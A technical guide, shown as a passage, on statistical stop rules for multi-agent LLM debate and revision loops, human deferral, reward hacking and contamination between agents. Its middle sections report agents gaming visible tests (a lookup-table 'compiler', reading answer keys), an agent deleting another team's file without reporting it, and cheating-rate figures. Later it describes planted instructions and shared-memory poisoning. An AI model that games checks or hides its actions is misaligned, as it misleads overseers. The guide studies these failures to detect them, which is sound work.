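A marginal-gain rule can end a loop because of one lucky or unlucky score. A statistical test combines the evidence from every round, and the developer decides in advance how often it may stop the loop by mistake. If the evidence stays weak, the controller can hand the decision to a person.

### Why checking after every round inflates error

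Suppose a controller stops a debate when a judge's agreement score passes a threshold, and a debate that hasn't settled has a 5% chance of passing it in any one round. With a single check, the false-stop rate is 5%. With a check after every round, the debate gets a new chance each time. If those chances are independent, the probability of at least one false stop in *n* rounds is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 23% over five rounds and 34% over eight. Scores from successive rounds usually resemble each other, which makes the inflation smaller but doesn't remove it.

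Optional stopping is the statistical term for letting the decision to stop depend on the data collected so far. According to *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), tests designed for a fixed sample size lose their guarantees under optional stopping. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) applies this to reasoning models, which can stop at any step, so the error to control is the chance of ever stopping wrongly during the run.

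The simplest correction is to divide the allowed error among the checks. A developer who wants at most 5% false stops over five rounds can choose a threshold that an unsettled debate passes only 1% of the time in each round. The total then stays within 5% regardless of how the rounds are related. The stricter threshold also delays many correct stops.

### Wald's test, step by step

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a better method in the 1940s for factory inspectors, who wanted to stop testing a batch as soon as the evidence was clear. It is called the sequential probability ratio test, and for a debate it works like this:

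1. The developer states two hypotheses. Under H₀, the models have not reached a useful agreement. Under H₁, they have.
2. From past debates, the developer estimates how likely each judge's score is under each hypothesis. This gives two curves, *f*₀ and *f*₁.
3. After each round, the controller computes ln[*f*₁(*s*)/*f*₀(*s*)], where *s* is the new score. The result is positive if the score is more typical of agreement and negative if it is more typical of disagreement.
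4. The controller adds this number to a running total, the log-likelihood ratio.
5. If the total reaches an upper boundary, the controller stops and accepts H₁. If it falls to a lower boundary, the controller stops and accepts H₀. Otherwise it runs another round.

The boundaries depend only on the allowed errors. If α is the allowed chance of accepting H₁ when H₀ is true, and β the allowed chance of the opposite mistake, they are

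upper = ln[(1 − β)/α] and lower = ln[β/(1 − α)].

With both errors set at 5%, the boundaries are ln 19 and −ln 19, or plus and minus 2.94.

The test works despite the repeated checks because every sequence of scores that ends at the upper boundary is at least 19 times as likely under H₁ as under H₀. The total probability of ending there is then also at least 19 times as high under H₁. Since no probability exceeds 1, the chance of ending there under H₀ is at most 1/19, or about 5.3%. This limit covers stops in all rounds combined, so further checks don't raise it.

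The strict limit is slightly above 5% because Wald's formulas treat the total as landing exactly on the boundary. The total usually goes past the boundary, which keeps the actual error lower. If the two curves are right and the scores are independent, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer rounds on average.

### A worked debate

Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, used Wald's test to decide when a debate between language models should end. After each round, a judge model scores the models' agreement from 0 to 1. Morandi describes the scores with beta distributions, a family of curves for numbers between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters. In one example, *f*₀ is Beta(3.5, 6), with an average score of 0.37, and *f*₁ is Beta(6, 3), with an average of 0.67. A score *s* then adds

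2.5 ln *s* − 3 ln(1 − *s*) − 0.577

to the total. A score of about 0.52 adds nothing, because it is equally likely under both hypotheses. Four invented debates show the possible endings:

| Judge's scores | Added to the total | Final total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 4.71 | 4.71 | stop after round 1: agreement |
| 0.60, then 0.70 | 0.895, then 2.143 | 3.038 | stop after round 2: agreement |
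| 0.20 | −3.93 | −3.93 | stop after round 1: no agreement |
| 0.55 in all eight rounds | 0.324 each time | 2.59 | reach the cap undecided |

The last debate leans toward agreement in every round, but too weakly to reach 2.94 before the cap. Its answer has no statistical backing, so the controller should record it separately from answers of debates that ended at either boundary.

In simulations with these curves, Wald's test averaged 2.38 rounds and chose the correct hypothesis 98.3% of the time. Stopping at the first score of 0.85 or more averaged 6.79 rounds and was right 79.5% of the time. Stopping when two successive scores differed by at most 0.05 was no better than chance. These results are a best case for Wald's test, because Morandi drew the scores independently from the same curves that the test used.

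### Results on real questions

Morandi then ran debates among GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.6 also serving as the judge. The questions were 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Both error targets were 5%, and each debate could last at most eight rounds.

| Method | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: model calls per question | MMLU: accuracy | MMLU: model calls per question |
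|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote, no debate | 99.0% | 3 | 94.4% | 3 |
| Five rounds of debate | 99.0% | 15 | 93.8% | 15 |
| Wald's test | 97.0% | 4.06 | 94.2% | 31.96 |

On GSM8K, the test stopped after an average of 1.01 rounds and used about a quarter as many calls as five rounds of debate. The two-point difference in accuracy amounts to four questions and could be due to chance. But a single vote used even fewer calls, so most of the reduction came from skipping unnecessary debate.

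On MMLU, 99.5% of the debates ran to the cap. Morandi had fitted the curves to 40 separate questions from each benchmark, using *f*₁ for debates that ended on a correct answer and *f*₀ for those that ended on a wrong one. On GSM8K, the judge's average agreement score was 0.85 for correct debates and 0.38 for wrong ones. On MMLU, the averages were 0.93 and 0.95, so the score carried almost no information about correctness and the total did not tend to move toward either boundary.

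A simpler rule, such as stopping at any score above 0.85, would have hidden this problem. It would have ended most MMLU debates immediately, and the developer might have taken the high scores as a sign of reliable answers.

The developer can also get the warning before running 32 calls per question, by calculating the average evidence per round (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) from the two curves. On MMLU it was at most about 0.1, so reaching 2.94 would take around 30 rounds. If the average evidence multiplied by the cap on rounds is well below the boundary, the developer needs a better judge or a different stop rule.

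The calibration sets were very small, though. At the accuracies in the main test, 40 questions would produce two or three wrong answers on MMLU and, on average, fewer than one on GSM8K, so the curves for wrong answers are probably fitted to a handful of debates. In one GSM8K debate, all three models answered 18, the judge gave a score of 1.00, and the total jumped to 266.7. That total mostly reflects how the fitted curves behave near 1, where the calibration set had few or no wrong answers to shape them, rather than overwhelming evidence that the answer was correct.

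### What correlated rounds do to the guarantee

Wald's test counts the evidence from each round as new. In a debate, the models have read one another's earlier answers, so a later score partly repeats an earlier one. Suppose the judge gives 0.65 in the first round, the models restate their positions, and the judge gives 0.65 again. Each score adds about 1.50, and the total of 2.99 passes the boundary, although the second round added no new evidence.

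Morandi simulated this effect with the Beta(3.5, 6) and Beta(6, 3) curves. With independent rounds, 1.5% of the debates without agreement ended in a false stop. The rate rose to 4.4% when the correlation between successive rounds was 0.41, and to 6.5%, above the 5% target, when it was 0.6. If every round repeated the first score exactly, the rate would be about 12% with a cap of eight rounds.

Debate can also change the scores in a way these simulations leave out. In Shu's experiment, one exchange of answers made the models nearly unanimous while accuracy hardly changed. A judge that scores agreement would give much higher scores after such an exchange, whether the answer was right or wrong. If curves were fitted to all rounds together, this normal effect of debate would count as evidence of correctness.

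A developer can check for both problems by saving complete debates on questions with known answers, replaying the stop rule on them and counting how often it stops on a wrong answer. If the rate is too high, the developer can raise the boundary or fit separate curves for each round.

### Tests based on betting

Wald's test also requires fixed hypotheses, which is awkward when the controller doesn't know in advance which answer it will test. Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, study a loop that asks one model the same question until a clear majority answer emerges. The leading answer can change along the way, and a version of Wald's test that sets its hypotheses from the early answers loses its guarantee. Wald designed the test to allow a check after every observation, though Singh and Chowdhury also blame the loss on checking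 after every response.

Their alternative is an e-process, which works like a gambler's bankroll. The controller starts with an imaginary $1 and bets at even odds that the next response will match a particular answer. If the model gives that answer at most half the time, the controller can't expect to profit. By Ville's inequality, the bankroll then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however often the controller checks it.

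If the gambler stakes half the bankroll each time, a match multiplies it by 1.5 and a mismatch by 0.5. Eight matches in a row turn $1 into $25.63, enough to pass $20 and certify the answer as the majority choice. Each answer has its own bankroll, so the test stays valid if the leading answer changes. The test divides the allowed error among the answers, giving larger shares to those that appear earlier. With a 10% limit, the first answer to appear gets 5%, so its bankroll must reach $20 instead of $10.

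This protection can require many more responses. On 500 mathematics problems, with up to 512 responses each, the betting rule used an average of 196 responses and reached 78.0% accuracy. Singh and Chowdhury's version of Wald's test, which has no guarantee in this setting, used an average of 18 and reached 76.4%. The betting rule certified an answer on 65.2% of the problems, and 94.5% of those answers were correct. Most of the incorrect certified answers occurred where the model's most likely answer was wrong, an error that more responses from the same model would not reveal.

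Lee and colleagues use two bankrolls to monitor a single model's reasoning. One grows when the model's provisional answer becomes more stable than its recent trend, and the controller accepts the answer. The other grows when stability falls, and the controller gives up on the question. The method needs no calibration data. It reached 57.4% accuracy with at most half the usual tokens. The best calibrated rule reached 44.1% when it could also give up on questions, and 54.5% when it could only accept answers early. Letting the reasoning run to the end gave 72.6%.

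The guarantee covers only false alarms about the stability signal, so a model can still settle firmly on a wrong answer. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) has the same limitation. It controls how often generation stops with too little evidence by its own measure, but does not guarantee that the text is true. To limit wrong answers, a controller needs data on which past answers were right.

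### The act-or-defer rule

*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses such data to decide whether a system should act on a debate's answer or pass the question to a person. It reduces the state of a debate to two numbers: the average probability the models give to the leading answer, and that answer's lead over the runner-up.

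1. Before deployment, the developer runs four-round debates on questions with known answers. For each round, the developer saves the state and whether the leading answer was right.
2. After each round of a new debate, the controller finds the 128, 256 and 512 past cases with the most similar states in that round.
3. For each group, it takes the share that was right and subtracts two allowances, one for differences between the past cases and the new one, and one for chance. The highest of the three results is the lower bound on the probability that the current answer is right.
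4. If the bound reaches a threshold, the system acts on the answer. Otherwise the debate continues, and the controller defers if the bound is still too low after round four.

For a group of *k* cases, the allowance for chance is

√[ln(12/0.03)/(2*k*)].

The 12 is the number of checks (three group sizes in each of four rounds), and the 0.03 is the chance that random variation makes any of the 12 bounds too high. The formula therefore already corrects for repeated testing. The allowance for random variation is 7.6 percentage points for 512 cases and 15.3 for 128. If 97% of 512 similar cases were right and the allowance for differences is 3 points, the lower bound is 97 − 3 − 7.6 = 86.4%.

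The threshold comes from an error budget, the largest share of cases in which the developer will accept a wrong action. Wang and colleagues split this budget into three parts. With a budget of 20%, 3 points cover the chance that a bound is too high, 2 points cover information lost by reducing the debate to two numbers, and 15 points cover answers that turn out wrong even though the bound was valid. The threshold is 100 − 15 = 85%, so the system acts on the answer in the example. A budget of 15% leaves 10 points for the third part, which raises the threshold to 90%, and the debate continues.

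The budget counts wrong actions among all cases, including those the system defers. If a system acts on 10 cases out of 100 and gets 5 wrong, it meets a 5% budget although half its actions were mistakes. A developer should therefore also check accuracy on the cases the system acts on.

The guarantee needs four assumptions:

- The past questions and the new one come from the same source, and each is independent of the others.
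- The controller computes the answer and the state in each round using only what has happened in the debate so far.
- Debates with similar states have similar chances of being right, and the allowance for differences is large enough to cover any variation.
- When the two numbers suggest that an answer is safe to act on, the full transcript would not lower its chance of being right by more than the 2 points set aside.

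Unlike Wald's test, this method doesn't require the rounds within a debate to be independent. The last two assumptions are harder to establish. Wang and colleagues ran checks that could have exposed clear violations, but passing those checks doesn't prove that the assumptions hold.

### How often the system acted

The debates involved Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B. Wang and colleagues averaged the results over ten random splits of each benchmark into past and new questions.

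| Benchmark | Error if the system always answers | Error budget | Share acted on | Accuracy when acting | Share deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 8% | 33% | 84.4% | 96.4% | 15.6% |
| ARC (school science) | 5% | 22% | 75.5% | 97.1% | 24.5% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 16% | 38% | 71.1% | 93.9% | 28.9% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 28% | 77% | 53.3% | 82.5% | 46.7% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 24% | 31% | 27.9% | 88.9% | 72.1% |
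| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 34% | 76% | 9.0% | 70.3% | 91.0% |

The system was more accurate when it acted than if it had always answered. But every error budget in the table is larger than the error from always answering, so at these settings the developer could meet the guarantee without a stopping test. On ARC, for example, a system that never deferred would be wrong about 5% of the time, and the budget is 22%.

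The budgets are so large partly because Wang and colleagues used the training data to choose the budget that let the system act most often while using no more than a tenth of the budget on wrong actions. A larger budget makes that condition easier to meet. They report that the system used only 9% to 12% of its budget on four benchmarks, but this mostly reflects the selection rule.

Fixed budgets show more clearly what the method can guarantee. With a budget of 15%, the system acted on 74.9% of BBH questions and 29.8% of MMLU-Pro questions, with accuracies of 98.5% and 98.0%. It deferred every question on the other four benchmarks. Even with a budget of 30%, it deferred every question on GPQA and MuSR. These two benchmarks have only 546 and 756 questions, and the models often get them wrong, so the controller had too few reliable past cases for comparison.

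With a 10% budget, the system couldn't have acted on any benchmark, because the threshold would be 95% and even 512 similar cases with no errors give a bound of only 92.4%. Reaching 95% would take about 1,200 such cases. If an application can accept wrong actions in only 1% or 2% of cases, the developer would also have to reduce the 5 points that Wang and colleagues set aside before calculating the threshold.

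The system also acted more often when it had more past cases to search. On MMLU-Pro with a 15% budget, it acted on 26.8% of questions with 5,319 past cases, but on only 0.1% with 1,329. With fewer cases, the nearest ones are less similar, and the allowance for differences grows.

Wang and colleagues tuned a much simpler rule, a plain confidence threshold, to act as often as their method. Its accuracy was within half a percentage point of their method's on the four benchmarks they compared. Their method has the advantage of turning a stated budget into a threshold and making the assumptions explicit. A developer with plenty of labelled examples and no need for a formal guarantee could use the simpler rule.

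### What calibration cannot cover

An average can hide a group of cases where the system does badly. Wang and colleagues also set a separate budget for each MMLU-Pro subject, in proportion to the models' error rate. Law, where the models were weakest, had a budget of 80%. The system acted on 74.3% of the law questions and got only 73.0% of those right. Scaling the budget to difficulty lets the system make the most mistakes where the models are least reliable. If wrong legal advice does as much harm as a wrong chemistry answer, both subjects should have the same limit.

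Calibration also applies only to the system and tasks that produced the data. A new model version, a revised prompt or a different mix of questions can change what a given score means. Lee and colleagues took a stopping rule calibrated for one model on AIME problems and tried it with other models and problem sets, where the threshold was often too cautious and wasted tokens. A threshold can also be too lenient, and the controller would then act on bad answers while its calculated bound still looked safe.

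To notice such a change, the developer needs recent evidence about the answers the system acts on. Reviewers see the deferred cases, but these are unusual by design and provide little evidence about the rest. The controller should also send reviewers a random sample of the cases it acted on. If they find no errors in 300 of these, the developer can be about 95% confident that the error rate among all the cases the system acts on is below 1%. Morandi recommends recalibrating when the share of debates that reach agreement changes by more than five percentage points. Monitoring this share takes less work but can miss a change that affects only correctness.

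An attacker can break the guarantee even if the system hasn't changed. Suppose the system acts wrongly on 30 of every 1,000 ordinary questions. An attacker who finds one of those 30 can submit it repeatedly, and the system will probably fail each time. The calibrated rate doesn't apply because the attacker isn't choosing questions at random. Morandi also notes that a debating agent could produce convincing agreement on a wrong answer and end the debate early. The experiments did not test this case. For an action that could cause serious harm, such as a large payment, the controller should require a person's approval no matter how high the bound is.

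### The load on reviewers

A person has to review each deferred case. If a service handles 1,000 cases a day and each review takes six minutes, deferring at the MMLU-Pro rate would create about 29 hours of work a day, enough for four full-time reviewers. The LogiQA rate would create 72 hours, and the MuSR rate 91. At the MuSR rate, the models would save the reviewers little work, and the service would also pay for four rounds of debate before most handovers.

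Many of those reviews would only confirm the models' answer. On MMLU-Pro, always answering would produce about 157 errors per 1,000 questions, and the system made 44 on the questions it answered. If its early answers were about as accurate as they would have been after four rounds, the other 113 errors were among the 289 questions it deferred, and the models would have been right on about 60% of those.

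The error budget doesn't count reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers got 15% of the 289 deferred questions wrong, they would add about 43 errors, almost as many as the system made. A developer should measure the accuracy of the whole process, including the reviewers, before assuming that deferred cases are safe.

A good handover can shorten the review. Morandi describes a prototype report that lists the claim in dispute, which models took each side and how their positions changed, what information might settle the question, and where to send the case next. The controller can try a stronger model before turning to a person, provided the developer has calibrated that model separately on the kind of harder-than-average cases it will receive.

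The developer also has to decide what happens when reviewers can't keep up. If they can review 200 cases a day and the system defers 289, the queue grows by 89 cases a day. Lowering the threshold would clear the queue, but it would also cause more wrong actions when the service is busiest. A safer controller keeps the threshold fixed, holds back unreviewed actions and accepts fewer new cases until the queue shrinks.

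## When a loop learns to satisfy its judge

Marginal-gain rules and statistical tests often treat a judge's score as a measure of the answer's quality. In many loops, though, the writer also receives the judge's comments and revises to meet them. Over several rounds, the score can rise because the answer has improved or because the drafts have become better suited to that judge. Reward hacking means raising a score without doing the task any better. In-context reward hacking happens within one conversation, with no training.

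### How a loop selects for its judge's mistakes

The writing model's weights never change, but it writes each new draft in response to the judge's criticism of the last one. Some of that criticism is correct, and acting on it improves the answer. Some of it reflects a quirk of the judge, such as a preference for long answers or certain phrases, and acting on it raises the score even if the answer is no better.

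A stop rule of the form "continue until the score is high enough" selects for the judge's mistakes even if the writer ignores every comment. Suppose a loop gets 60 of 100 tasks right on the first draft and never gets the other 40 right. The judge accepts every right answer, but it also accepts a wrong one 10% of the time, independently in each round. After one round it has accepted 64 answers, and 94% of them are right. The controller sends the rest back for revision. After ten rounds, the judge has accepted about 65% of the wrong answers. The pass rate has risen from 64% to about 86% although no answer has improved, and only 70% of the accepted answers are right.

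Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that keeping the high-scoring outputs is enough to concentrate a scorer's errors, even if no model has identified the weakness. A uniform error, however, doesn't change the ranking. If a judge gives every draft half a point too much, the controller can still pick the best one, but a fixed threshold would end the loop too early.

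*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop that reduced its measured error by breaking the judge rather than persuading it. One model repeatedly rewrote the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and the loop kept whichever version came closest to the reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with dummy text. The judge then returned prose with no ratings, and the program filled in a 3 for every item. Because a 3 was closer to the average human rating than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop kept the broken instructions.

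### The essay experiment

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) were the first to show in-context reward hacking by comparing a judge's scores with human ratings on the same rubric. They started with 23 human-written college application essays. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, played both author and judge under different instructions. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 for grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality, and suggested changes. The author then rewrote the essay, and the loop ran for five rounds.

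Three people rated each version, and nobody rated two versions from the same run. The researchers also gave each version to an offline judge, which was the same model without the earlier conversation.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ratings and levelled off, while the human ratings fell in the last round. The judge and the raters agreed closely only on grammar and punctuation. The offline judge's scores stayed near the human ratings.

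Pan and colleagues suggest that an author and judge based on the same model share blind spots, so the edits move toward essays that both wrongly rate highly. But shared blind spots should have inflated the offline judge's scores too, so at least part of the inflation seems to have come from the conversation that the online judge had read.

The researchers also varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. When the author and judge both saw one round or both saw three, the judge's scores diverged from the human ratings, and the gap was larger with three. When one saw more than the other, the gap was not statistically significant. But with only 23 essays in each setting, the experiment could have missed a real gap.

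GPT-4 showed a smaller gap than GPT-3.5, and human ratings of its essays rose in the later rounds. Stronger models may therefore be less prone to the problem, but a comparison of two old models can't establish a trend.

A separate 2024 study, whose lead author is also named Pan, had models revise tweets to make them more engaging, and the tweets became more toxic. That loop didn't score toxicity, whereas in the essay experiment the judge's scores were inaccurate for the very quality they were supposed to measure.

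### Later studies of revision loops

Later work suggests that a judge's comments often help, but that its scores can overstate the improvement. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven current models wrote and graded projects in all 49 pairings, with three rounds in each run. The average score rose from 59% to 76%. Graders that had not helped write the projects gave the final versions 73%, compared with 65% for versions that the writers had revised without feedback.

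When a model graded its own final project, its score was about 9 percentage points higher than the average from the other graders. The difference ranged from 37 points higher for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 7 points lower for Claude Opus 5.5. Some of this is general leniency, because the models that overrated their own work also tended to give everyone high marks.

In *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a system revised 30 machine-learning papers, running new experiments where a reviewer model's comments called for them. That reviewer's average score rose by 1.16 points between the original and the best version. The score from a second reviewer model, whose comments the system never saw, rose by 0.65. Vats and colleagues reasonably take the second gain as evidence of real improvement, though it was only a little over half as large as the first. Both figures also use each paper's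 highest-scoring version, so lucky scores inflate them.

Scores can rise even when the loop isn't allowed to improve the substance. *Review Arcade* (2026) describes ten rounds of review and editing under instructions that ruled out major changes to a paper's content. The reviewer's score rose for 36% of papers and fell for 22%. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), rewriting by Claude Opus 4.8 raised the average score by 0.289 after one round and 0.410 after two, and a third round added little. Three rounds with GPT-5.5 raised it by only 0.080. The gain depended on how well the rewriter and reviewer matched.

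### Coding agents and hidden tests

Reward hacking is easier to measure in code, because researchers can hide some of the tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 30 programs, ranging from a small text parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests of individual features. Hidden (held-out) tests combined those features without adding new requirements. The reward hacking gap is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden tests.

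In one run, an agent had to write a C compiler. It first produced a genuine 7,900-line compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version was a lookup table that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search method selected the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

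Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and the features failed when used together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues include these failures in the gap, though they don't consider them deliberate. The distinction makes little difference for a stop rule, since the visible score is equally misleading in both cases.

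The clearest figures on the number of steps come from *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier study by the same researchers, which *SpecBench* reprints as an appendix, separate from the results of its own 30 tasks. In the earlier study, three models from late 2025 tried to speed up 43 GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The agents could see how fast each kernel ran alone, but not the hidden measure, which was whether the kernel sped up the training of a whole model.

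After 10 steps, the share of tasks with a visible speed-up was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a real one, and after 100 steps it was 57.8 points higher. If a loop keeps its fastest kernel so far, its number of visible successes can rise but not fall with more steps, while its hidden results may not improve. The study counts every kernel that is faster when run alone but not in training as reward hacking, so some of these cases may be genuine optimisations that didn't carry over.

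In SpecBench, the gap also persisted as the search continued, and the worst cases got worse in several settings. The trend was less uniform than in the kernel study.

### How often current models cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

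The table combines rates from Gray Swan's page with others reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
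| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a developer who switches to a cheaper model to afford more rounds may get a loop that cheats much more often. Gemini 3.8 Flash would also be a poor judge for such a loop. In Alexander's experiment, it gave a perfect score to 51% of the submissions it graded, including six of the 21 first drafts it graded, leaving their writers little to fix.

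Cheating rates also depend on the test, so a model that rarely cheats on one may cheat more often on another. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 cybersecurity runs per model, including 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7.

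The wording of the stop rule may also matter. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% of the agents cheated in the first round.

### Which remedies have worked

Held-out checks are the best-supported way to detect the problem. Running the hidden tests once would have exposed the lookup table. Wahi recommends a warning whenever the score on visible cases rises and the score on held-out cases doesn't. With only ten held-out cases, however, each case is worth 10 percentage points, so many small but real gains would also trigger the warning.

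The agent must have no way to read the held-out answers. Some of Wahi's agents found stored answer keys and scored 100%, though their true success rate was 68%. Wahi now adds canary cases, which no agent can pass legitimately, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating.

Showing the agent more tests is less dependable. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 percentage points on the database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler.

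Some evidence, mainly from the offline judge in the essay experiment, also supports hiding the conversation from the judge. Vats and colleagues likewise gave their reviewer no earlier drafts or scores. But the judge must still see the material it needs to check the answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that revisions did harm in both one-round and three-round loops when they followed comments from a judge that couldn't see the source.

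For questions with a definite answer, the judge can work out its own answer before reading the writer's. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), this cut the rate at which a judge accepted wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. This method can't help when the judge's own answer is wrong, an objection stated in the title of *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026).

Rotating judges is a plausible remedy, but the evidence for it is thin. *Qualixar OS* (2026) describes a controller that changes the judge when scores rise suspiciously fast and, if the risk looks high, discards the round and repeats it with new judges. The paper gives thresholds but no measured reduction in reward hacking. Rotation should help with one judge's quirks, such as Haiku's generous scoring of its own work, but it won't help with mistakes that all the judges share. When Alexander planted seven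 faults, one at a time, in a good project, only the use of simulated data clearly lowered the scores.

Running fewer rounds gives the loop less opportunity to exploit the judge, and often sacrifices little improvement. In Alexander's experiment, the first revision added 13 percentage points and the second only 5. About half of the third-round score changes were no larger than the differences a grader produced when rescoring the same project. But a low cap on rounds doesn't make the score trustworthy, since the kernel loops already had a gap of 26.4 points after ten steps.

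Asking the agent to inspect sudden score jumps had mixed results. In the kernel study, the model reviewed the history of its run for signs of cheating after every new best score. With these reviews, reward hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1% of kernel tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems. Reviews after a random 15% of steps also reduced it on the kernel tasks, but reviews after 10% or 20% did not, which suggests that chance explains some of the differences. The model was reviewing its own code, and the loop still rewarded the visible score. A separate reviewer with the power to reject a version might do better, but this experiment didn't test one.

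When an inspection finds cheating, rejecting that one version may not be enough. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes models that played ten word games in a row with a hidden way to see the solution. Models that had used it once were much more likely to use it again if they kept their memory of earlier games.

### Using scores in a stop rule

A rising score isn't enough reason to run another round, because the score can keep rising after the work has stopped improving. Before running more rounds, the controller should test for improvement with a check that the writer hasn't seen. For a program, the check can be a set of hidden tests. For an essay or report, it can be a different model with no access to the conversation, with people rating a sample to check that model. The gain should also be larger than the usual variation in the judge's scores. In Alexander's experiment, repeated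 scores for the same project differed by almost 4 percentage points on average, so a two-point rise was weak evidence of improvement.

A high score doesn't prove the work is complete. The controller can use the visible score to decide when a draft is ready for the hidden check, and accept the draft only if it passes both. It should run the hidden check sparingly and keep the details from the writer. If it sends hidden failures back for repair, the loop starts optimizing for those tests, and the developer needs new ones for the final decision. Even a pass or fail result reveals information about the hidden tests if the loop can keep trying until it passes.

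If a draft passes the visible check but fails the hidden one, more rounds against the same visible check are unlikely to fix the hidden failure. The controller can instead return to an earlier version, change the feedback or defer to a person. In the compiler run, the genuine program would have scored 43% on hidden tests and the lookup table 0%, showing that the genuine program was better but that neither was finished.

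## How one bad output affects later rounds and other agents

Contamination is the effect of a bad output on later rounds, or on other models that receive it or something derived from it as input. How it spreads depends on what is wrong with the output.

- An accidental error, such as a wrong figure, spreads when later steps build on it or copy it.
- Unsafe content, such as a half-finished plan to delete protected records, spreads when another agent treats it as work to complete.
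- A planted instruction is text that an attacker has written so that models will obey it and, in some cases, repeat it to other models.

### The routes into later rounds

The most direct route is the conversation history, which the controller sends again with each call. If the controller removes a message from the history, its content can still reach later rounds in other ways:

- A summary can repeat a claim from messages that the controller has since dropped.
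- Shared memory, a store that several agents read and write, can keep a claim after the conversation that produced it has ended.
- Files can carry notes or code from one round to another, or from one run to the next.
- Tool results can return text that an earlier round saved, or instructions that an attacker placed on a web page.
- Agents can send the claim to one another in messages.

Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that shared memory makes it much harder to return a system to a clean state. The controller would have to find every agent that had read the bad entry and everything those agents had written since.

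One agent's output can affect another without any readable message passing between them. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, gives the example of an agent that sets up a shared tool called `normalize_data` to write dates with the year first. A second agent calls `normalize_data` expecting the month first. The tool runs and the log records a success, but the second agent's analysis is wrong.

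Agents that a developer believes are separate may also be able to communicate. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) started two containers (isolated environments for running programs) using a coding agent's default settings. A program in one container could read fresh text from the other over a shared network, unless the receiving container's network was switched off. The researchers supplied the address and used no model, so the test shows that the path exists but not that agents would find it.

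### How a summary keeps a bad claim alive

Suppose an agent is choosing a software library for a company. In round 3 it writes, "A forum post says the licence allows commercial use. I haven't checked." By round 20 the context is nearly full, so the controller replaces the first 15 rounds with a summary, which includes the line "Licence: commercial use allowed." In round 25 the agent recommends the library.

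If a check flags the round 3 message at that point, deleting it has no effect because the model no longer reads it. A search for the original wording would miss the summary. The claim now seems more certain, because the summary left out the source and the note that the agent hadn't checked it.

Summaries can also weaken a statement. Wu and colleagues cite research in which summaries and handoff notes kept the topic of a rule but lost its force. They also cite other research in which rebuilding a context increased the authority of untrusted text. Agents can cause similar changes when they relay messages in their own words.

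### A model's own errors

A model may make more mistakes after reading its earlier ones, even if it doesn't reuse any of the wrong answers. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this with a deliberately easy task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The model received a dictionary that gave each five-letter word a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, it got one word, looked up its number and added that to a running total. If the total was 12 and the word was worth −30, the right answer was −18.

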